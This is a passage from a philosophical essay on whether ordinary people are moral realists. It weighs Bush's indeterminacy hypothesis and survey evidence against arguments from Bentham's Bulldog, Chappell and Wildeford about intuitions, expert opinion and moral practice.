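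In Clearer Thinking's *Mapping metaethics* (2023), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bush explained his view with the example of two friends planning a barbecue. Alex thinks it might rain, and Sam replies that it will either rain or not, so they should take the chance. Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, and on one interpretation it will rain in some universes and stay dry in others. It would be absurd to ask which interpretation Alex and Sam are committed to, because nothing they said depends on it. Bush suspects that people who say "murder is wrong" are usually not committed to a metaethical theory either, and that philosophers have read their own theories into the statement.

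The comparison with quantum mechanics makes the hypothesis easy to understand, but also makes it look stronger than it is. Alex and Sam could live their whole lives without the interpretation of quantum mechanics mattering to them, whereas people do sometimes ask whether a moral claim is just somebody's opinion, or whether one society has any business judging another. A realist can also reply that people can hold a commitment without being aware of it. English speakers follow grammar rules they could not state, and they might assume in the same way that moral truth is stance-independent. Bush denies that ordinary moral claims contain even an implicit metaethical position, but showing this would take a close study of how people talk and argue.

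Bush's evidence in the interview was that survey answers are "all over the place" and that people struggle to understand the questions. Indeterminacy would explain both, but so would pluralism combined with bad questions. Trouble with a survey also doesn't prove that somebody has no view. A blogger with a quite definite position complains in *Part I* that he might be unable to answer a multiple-choice survey honestly, because he accepts some claims associated with realism and others associated with antirealism.

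Greenberg suggested that people have a quick, strong feeling that some acts are simply bad, and not just bad for them, and that surveys pick up the theories they come up with afterwards. Bush found this plausible as a criticism of surveys, and wanted more research on the moral judgements people make in real situations with something at stake. But he doubted that the feeling is widely shared and said he doesn't have it himself, although he allowed that years of studying the subject may have made him unusual. The point matters for Dancy's version of the presumption, which starts from moral experience, because people could have no theory of morality and still experience it as Dancy says they do.

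The presumptive argument needs ordinary people to be realists about morality in general, and only one of the four main hypotheses gives it that.

| Hypothesis | What most people think | Are ordinary people realists, as the argument requires? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform realism | Moral claims are true or false independently of anyone's stance | Yes |
| Pluralism | This holds for some moral issues and not for others | Only about some issues, such as robbery |
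| Antirealism | No moral claim is true independently of people's stances | No, and common sense favours the other side |
| Indeterminacy | Nothing definite either way | No, because they have no position to appeal to |

Bush told Greenberg that people's moral talk would be uniform enough if 99% of them spoke one way and 1% another. Greenberg also asked whether a philosopher could say that only claims about stance-independent facts are truly moral claims. Bush replied that such claims might turn out to be 2% of moral talk. A philosopher could study that 2%, but could hardly call the result common sense.

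### Citing surveys that he distrusts

Bush nevertheless uses surveys against realists. Citing Pölzler and Wright's survey, he has written online that about 75% of people favour antirealist positions when researchers explain the options to them, and he called the evidence against widespread realism quite strong. He added that the participants were all in the United States and came from groups likely to lean antirealist, such as students. In the YouTube exchange he also cited a 2024 study by Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra, who found that most people do not believe in objective moral progress, knowledge or error. They found similar results among philosophers and philosophy students.

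Relying on survey results is awkward for Bush, who thinks that most participants misread such questions. In 2020, Bush and Moss wrote that if people understand as little as the two of them suspect, the evidence for pluralism is "simply vitiated". Yet a 2025 paper by Moss, Bush and others began by saying that earlier work "has established" that laypeople do not consistently treat moral questions as objective. The two statements are compatible if the later one is only about how people answer, not what they believe. The 75% figure is harder to defend this way, because Bush offers it as evidence of what people find intuitive.

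An either-or argument would remove most of the tension, because the presumption lacks support whether or not the surveys measure what people think about moral truth. If they do, most people are not uniform realists, since participants in nearly every study gave mixed or mainly antirealist answers. If they don't, realists cannot cite them either, and must rely on the evidence they had before. Pölzler and Wright, in their review of the field, call that evidence "surprisingly weak". It consists largely of introspection and of impressions philosophers have formed in classrooms or among the people around them.

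Bush makes both halves of this argument but does not join them in either the 2020 paper or the YouTube exchange. He comes closest in the YouTube exchange, where he asks whether Pölzler and Wright's results mean that most people are relativists and answers, "No, but it is better than anecdotes and the self-reports of philosophers."

The argument doesn't account for surveys that are flawed but still provide some evidence. Several of the misreadings that Bush and Moss describe make people more likely to give the antirealist answer. Someone who is unsure about the facts, or imagines special circumstances, will say that both sides could be right. If enough people do this, most respondents could be realists even though most gave the antirealist answer. Other misreadings have the opposite effect, as when a cultural relativist says that one of two Americans must be mistaken, and nobody knows the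 net effect of these errors. So although realists can't claim that a corrected survey would support them, Bush can't treat the uncorrected ones as strong evidence against realism, and his remark about the 75% is stronger than his own criticisms justify.

Pölzler and Wright would say that their survey avoids these criticisms because they explained the subject and checked that participants understood it. Bush and Moss see a serious problem with this approach, because teaching people philosophical distinctions shifts the research from what they do think to what they would think after some training. They also doubt that people can learn the distinctions during a short survey. Many of Pölzler and Wright's participants did need a second attempt at sorting the example sentences.

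Instruction can help people report an opinion they already hold. Someone who learns the word "symmetrical", for example, can use it for a pattern she had already noticed. Half of Pölzler and Wright's participants gave consistently antirealist answers across several tasks, which is some evidence that they had a view. But they gave all those answers in one sitting, after the same lesson, so they may have formed the view during that session. Researchers could find out more by giving different groups different lessons and questioning them again some weeks later. Bush would have to be equally suspicious of a realist result, because if a lesson can turn people with no position into antirealists, a slightly different lesson might turn them into realists.

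Another remedy is to spell out the reasons in the answers. In a 2018 study that Beebe considers the best direct measure so far, Jennifer Cole Wright let participants say that an act is wrong because of the kind of act it is, regardless of what the person or community thinks. The other answers made its wrongness depend on the attitudes of the individual or the community. With these options, the driver who thinks that one side must be mistaken because of a convention would not be counted as an objectivist. About 78% of participants chose the objectivist answer for some issues and not for others. People may have misread these options too, but the result fits pluralism much better than uniform realism.

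Realists can also object that a lack of evidence for folk realism is not evidence against it. That is true, but it does not help the presumptive argument, because its defenders claim that ordinary people are realists and so need to give some reason to believe it. They may have a little evidence from teaching. A philosopher who has talked about ethics with hundreds of students has learned something about how people think, even if the students are an unrepresentative sample and the philosopher has a stake in the answer. That could support a guess about the public, but it hardly justifies placing a burden of proof on everyone who disagrees.

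The objection has more force against Bush's positive claims. Indeterminacy is a theory about people's minds, and the failure of surveys to find realists does not establish it. Bush and Moss also write that their explanation for the varied answers, that people misunderstand the questions, "plausibly stands as a default interpretation" until someone conclusively rules it out. They have data to support this explanation, but Bush would not let a realist demand such conclusive evidence from an opponent.

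## The dispute with Bentham's Bulldog and the replies of other realists

Realists can answer Bush without waiting for better surveys by arguing that the public does share their view, that philosophers are better judges than the public, that people are entitled to trust how morality seems to them, or that people's moral behaviour reveals a belief in realism whatever they tell researchers. Bentham's Bulldog made all four arguments in *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, published around the end of 2022. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) restated much of the case in *Debate*, the thread that began with *Morality is Objective* on 24 June, and drew responses from Bush, Chappell and others.

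Within a day, Bush had linked to two long rebuttals on his blog. *Bentham's Blunder* answers an earlier blog post on moral realism, and *Moral Realist Quackery* answers the blog version of the new post. He told the forum that he did not find the case "even a little persuasive" and that he was more than 99% confident in antirealism.

### Whether the public shares the intuition

In *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, Bentham's Bulldog is "supremely confident" that ordinary people would say that torturing infants for fun is wrong and would still be wrong even if nobody thought so. He ran a Twitter poll on this, and 82.6% agreed. He called the poll small and did not say how many people took part. People who answer a philosophy blogger's polls are also unlikely to resemble the general public.

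He also cites *The Folk Probably Do Think What You Think They Think*, a 2013 paper by Dunaway, Edmonds and Manley about how well philosophers predict non-philosophers' answers. But philosophers can predict an answer without knowing what people mean by it, so Bush could accept that any philosopher would have predicted that a large majority would answer "yes" and still deny that the majority are realists.

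A better sample would not remove this difficulty. In another forum comment, Bush says he thinks undeserved pain is bad whatever others think of it, just as he thinks pineapple tastes good on pizza whatever others think, yet he is an antirealist about both. He argues that people are realists about the pain only if they think it would be bad even if neither they nor the person in pain thought so.

The Twitter question seems to meet this condition, since "no one" includes the person answering. But an antirealist can still say yes, so Bush's own test is too easy to pass. For example, a woman might believe that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of whoever is judging. If she imagines a world in which everyone, including her, approves of torturing infants, she can still judge the torture wrong by the standards she holds now. In the same way, she might refuse a drug that would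 make her enjoy cruelty, although she knows she would be glad of it afterwards.

| View of the person answering | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Nobody's approval affects whether the torture is wrong |
| Relativism, judging by her own present standards | Yes | Those standards condemn the torture |
| Expressivism | Yes | She opposes the torture even in the imagined world |
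| Relativism, judging by the imagined society's standards | No | That society approves |
| Error theory | No | Nothing is morally wrong |
| No settled view | Probably yes | She is horrified by the act and takes the question to be about that |

The poll is therefore some evidence against error theory and one kind of relativism among the people who answered. Few of the dissenters can have approved of torturing infants, so at least some people probably understood that the question was about more than whether the act is wrong. It would be more useful to ask whether the standards people hold now could be mistaken even after they had reflected on them as fully as possible. A realist can say yes, but the woman in the example would find it hard to.

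Bentham's Bulldog has an advantage here because he counts anyone who accepts *some* stance-independent moral truths as a realist. It wouldn't matter to him if people who were realists about torturing infants turned out to be relativists about abortion.

### Whether philosophers are better judges

If the public disagreed with him, Bentham's Bulldog would still trust his own reflective judgement and that of qualified philosophers "significantly more than I trust the folk." Most philosophers are also moral realists. According to figures that commenters give under *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, 62% of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey favoured moral realism and about 26% antirealism. Among specialists in metaethics, 65.4% were realists, barely more than among philosophers in general, so there is little sign that studying the question closely turns people into realists.

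One commenter compares these specialists with philosophers of religion, 69.5% of whom are theists. Few atheists would treat that figure as strong evidence for God, because religious people are more likely to take up the subject. Similarly, people who already find realism attractive may be more likely to take up moral philosophy. The commenter does not show that this happens, but nobody in the thread offers evidence against it.

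Bush's own objection is that professional philosophers may not think about morality as other people do. Realist readings of moral claims could be "largely parochial features" of how academics speak and think. This would not show that the philosophers are wrong, since physicists also think about motion differently from other people, and we trust them more for it. The objection works only against realists who say that common sense supports their view. A realist who relies on expert opinion has replaced the presumptive argument with a different one, to which Bush's argument about the public does not directly apply.

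The new argument also has a weakness. A majority of experts is good evidence when the experts reached their view on good grounds, but some philosophers, such as Brink, start out as realists because they think everyone does. Nobody knows how many of the 62% did the same. If many did, their agreement depends partly on the claim about the public that Bush disputes, so it can't be used to replace that claim.

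The 62% also disagree about what they are accepting. Some are naturalists, who identify moral facts with ordinary facts, such as facts about what increases wellbeing. Bush already believes that there are facts about wellbeing and sees no practical difference in calling them moral. He told another forum member, David Mathers, that he doesn't necessarily insist that naturalist theories are false. He aims to reject irreducible normativity, the idea that there are facts about what we should do that we can't restate as facts about how things are. Mathers then asked how Bush could be over 99% confident in antirealism if some naturalist theories might be true but trivial, and Bush's next reply did not address the figure. His confidence makes most sense if it concerns only irreducible normativity. The 99% would then be less striking, but the survey figure would also overstate support for the realism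 that he and Bentham's Bulldog are arguing about.

Bentham's Bulldog does not defer to majorities himself. He is a utilitarian, although only 30.6% of philosophers favour consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. But he says that disagreement among his peers "dramatically reduces" his confidence in utilitarianism. By that standard, the PhilPapers figures modestly support realism, but they give him no reason to compare antirealism, which about a quarter of philosophers hold, with doubt about the external world.

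### Trusting how things seem

A realist who doesn't rely on the views of the public or of philosophers can appeal to phenomenal conservatism, the principle that if something seems true to a person, that person has some reason to believe it unless there is reason for doubt. Michael Huemer is one of its main defenders. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of someone who seems to see a table, and who should believe it is there unless they have grounds to think they are hallucinating. He thinks we know the law of non-contradiction in much the same way, and that we know torturing babies is wrong even more securely than we know the table is there.

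Bentham's Bulldog adds that people who reject intuitions have to use them. Many people misjudge probabilities, for example by thinking that A and B together are more likely than A alone, and we know this is a mistake only because it seems impossible on reflection. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses intuitions altogether. It doesn't show that every intuition deserves much trust, and he agrees that we should revise them as we learn more.

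The usual objection to phenomenal conservatism is that it would give people reason to believe absurd things. Peter Markie imagined someone whose brain malfunction makes it seem to them that a certain walnut tree was planted on April 24, 1914. To avoid such cases, *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* offers a narrower principle, "Wise Phenomenal Conservatism", on which we have some reason to believe a claim if it seems true to competent observers after careful reflection.

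Bush doubts that people have seemings of the sort philosophers describe. If he has any about moral realism, they support antirealism. To him, calling one goal more rational than another is like calling one person's birthday more rational than another's. He also argues that, even if phenomenal conservatism is true, it gives a realist only a private justification, which should carry little weight with anyone to whom things seem different.

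If both men report accurately how things seem to them, then on the original principle Bentham's Bulldog has some reason to be a realist and Bush has some reason to be an antirealist. Both may be reasonable, but neither has a presumption in his favour that the other must accept. The narrower principle helps the realist less. Bush has studied these questions for years, so it is hard to see why he wouldn't be a competent observer too. If he is, his reaction gives everyone, including realists, a reason to doubt realism, just as a realist philosopher's reaction gives everyone a reason to believe it.

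Learning about the disagreement should also affect each man's confidence. If I see a table and a friend with good eyesight looks at the same spot and sees nothing, I should look again. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that a moral belief needs confirmation when people disagree about it and there is no independent reason to prefer one side. Bentham's Bulldog replies that few people lack his intuition, citing the Twitter poll and the majority of philosophers. He also thinks there are independent reasons to discount the few who lack it. He says that antirealists tend to hold other false views, that they give moral intuitions too little weight, and that many of them are confused about what moral sentences mean. He compares them to critics of quantum mechanics who don't understand the theory.

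These answers make his reply depend partly on evidence about other people, because he uses claims about how many people share his intuition to defend it against doubt. The charge that antirealists give intuitions too little weight is not an independent objection, because how much weight intuitions deserve is part of the dispute.

The charge of confusion could be true, but he can't apply it only to people who disagree with him. Bush and Moss found that most untrained people they studied misunderstood questions about objective moral truth, so if confusion is a reason to ignore those who answer no, it is also a reason to ignore many who answer yes. Bush suspects that the realists are the confused ones, because he doubts that irreducible normativity is intelligible.

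A realist might compare Bush to a colour-blind person, whose failure to see red gives the rest of us no reason to doubt that we see it. But we can show a colour-blind person that we see red. Several of us can separately sort the same objects by colour, and he can check that our piles match each other and an instrument's readings. Realists have no comparable way to show Bush that they are detecting something. Agreement among realists would be some evidence, but shared training could also explain it.

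Phenomenal conservatism may therefore allow a realist to remain a realist, but it gives Bush, or someone with no view, little reason to become one. *Contra Bentham's Bulldog on Moral Realism*, a reply by an undecided forum user who thought a plausible case could be made either way, describes Bentham's Bulldog's arguments as "not very persuasive to me". This is only one reader, but a presumption ought to influence undecided readers in particular.

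Some of the best examples Bentham's Bulldog gives concern foolish desires. In one, a man doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. To avoid a pinprick on Monday, he chooses agony every Tuesday until the sun burns out, knowing that he will scream for it to stop. He has made no factual mistake and is doing what he wants. If he is nevertheless irrational, he seems to have a reason, independent of his desires, to avoid the agony. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that moral reasons follow easily from reasons of this kind.

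Bush would deny that the man's goals are irrational, since he thinks goals are just facts about people. Many readers will find that harder to accept than his views on morality. But when Bentham's Bulldog says it is an "ordinary assumption in normal life" that some things aren't worth pursuing, this is again a claim about what people think. Someone who calls the man a fool may be thinking of how badly he will want the pain to stop when Tuesday comes, which is an appeal to his later desires. Bentham's Bulldog objects that the man would also regret the pinprick on every day except Tuesday, which is true, though he would hardly regret it as much.

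### Arguments as invitations

Chappell, who is also a realist, thinks it doesn't matter whether most people accept an argument's premises. "Arguments are invitations," he told Bush under *Morality is Objective*, and people who don't accept the premises are free to decline, but that doesn't make the argument bad, just as a party isn't bad just because most people wouldn't enjoy it. In his view, a good argument surprises, enlightens or helps people who already accept its premises, by making them choose between giving up a premise and accepting the conclusion.

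Bush answers that realists often describe realism as common sense, put the burden of proof on antirealists and call them radical sceptics. Bentham's Bulldog repeatedly calls views like Bush's "crazy", which suggests that people who don't share his reaction are making an error. Bush wonders why Bentham's Bulldog chooses that word if he only means to report how things seem to him.

Chappell is right about what makes an argument good, and Bush said that his low opinion of the case did not rest only on whether people share its premises. But if arguments for realism are invitations, people can decline them without explaining why, so antirealists have no special burden of proof, which is what Bush set out to show. Chappell can accept this, because his case for realism starts from his own sense that some goals, such as promoting happiness, are more warranted than their opposites. When another commenter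 called this "just vibes", Chappell replied that everyone has fundamental assumptions, and that agreement with his comment showed only that many people share his.

Bush also thinks that public opinion matters because it helps determine what moral words mean. A realist could reply that words can refer to things their users don't understand. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew it was H2O, and "wrong" might similarly refer to a stance-independent property even if most people who use the word have no theory about it. Bush anticipates that realists may separate what people think from what their words mean, and says he would then probably reject their account of language or their methods, which leaves the matter unsettled. But the comparison with water doesn't restore the presumption in favor of realism. Chemists had to find out what water was made of before they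 could say what the word had referred to all along, and realists would likewise have to show that the moral property exists.

### What moral practice reveals

Realists can also appeal to how people behave. Besides the habits Bush discussed on YouTube, such as admitting moral mistakes, *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* cites deliberation. Bentham's Bulldog writes that when we wonder whether abortion is wrong, "we're trying to discover, not invent, the answer," and thinks this would make no sense if the answer were whatever somebody said it was.

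But people can discover things about what they have invented. One commenter points out that people made up the rules of baseball and could have chosen others, yet the number of strikes that puts a batter out isn't a matter of opinion. Someone deliberating about abortion may be trying to find out what a fetus can feel, whether she would accept the same reasoning in other cases, or which of two commitments matters more to her, and she can be wrong about any of these. The same point weakens another argument in the post, that moral philosophers could not make surprising discoveries if morality were made up, since chess players have made many such discoveries about a game that people invented.

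Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that anyone who argues about morality assumes that there is a right answer. In the comments, two of his readers debated this using the example of a man who tortures kittens. If the man cares about suffering and has somehow overlooked that the kittens are suffering, a critic can change his mind by pointing this out, whether or not either of them is a realist. If he believes that the gods command the torture and his critic is a utilitarian, they may never agree, even if both are realists. Both arguments would go the same way with or without realism, so the fact that people argue is poor evidence that they are realists.

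The other reader replied that realists leave open the possibility of a decisive argument, while relativists have no motive to change their minds. Even if that is a benefit of believing in realism, it doesn't show that people do believe in it. Bush predicts that people who argue about morality nearly always appeal to each other's values and hardly ever to stance-independent facts, but he cites no study of real arguments. Khoo and Knobe's experiment offers some relevant evidence. When the two sides came from different cultures, participants were more willing to say that both were right, but no less likely to see a real disagreement. Many of them may therefore not think that a real disagreement requires a single right answer.

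Chappell raised a harder problem in his exchange with Peter Wildeford in the comments on Bentham's Bulldog's post. Wildeford argued that moral questions make sense once we say which standard we are using. On his view, there is an objective answer to whether an act is wrong according to utilitarianism, but not to whether it is simply wrong. Chappell replied that if we specify the standard fully, only trivial questions of logic remain. He argued that someone who knows exactly what Nazism and liberalism imply can still ask which is better justified, and that someone who knows which moral theory she accepts can still wonder whether to hedge in case it is mistaken.

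Wildeford proposed replacements for these questions. We can ask which view is more consistent or better fits our considered judgements, and we can hedge between theories if we have some higher standard for doing so. These cover much of what people want to know when they compare political or moral views, but Chappell says he wants to know which standards are "really warranted". Wildeford has to say that this is not a real question, which counts against his view if people commonly ask it. Chappell, though, spoke only of "my own normative thought". A 2024 study by Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra found that most people don't believe in objective moral error, which is some evidence that others think differently, though Bush himself has doubts about such surveys.

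Earlier in the exchange, Chappell asked whether Wildeford would treat reasoning about facts in the same way. Every emerald anyone has examined is green. It is also "grue", a word philosophers use for things that are green if discovered before some date, such as 2030, and blue if discovered later. We think it reasonable to expect future emeralds to be green and not grue, and Chappell asked what makes that so if all standards depend on our goals. Wildeford answered that beliefs, unlike moral values, have accuracy as a built-in goal. Chappell replied that people who expect green emeralds and people who expect grue ones both want to be accurate, so that goal doesn't determine who is being reasonable.

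Wildeford called this "a highly effective reply" and accepted that what counts as reasonable belief also depends on a goal, though one that nearly everybody shares. Bush likewise sees no good reason to be a realist about norms outside morality. Many people will find this position harder to accept than moral antirealism, and it gives realists an argument that doesn't rely on claims about what the public thinks.
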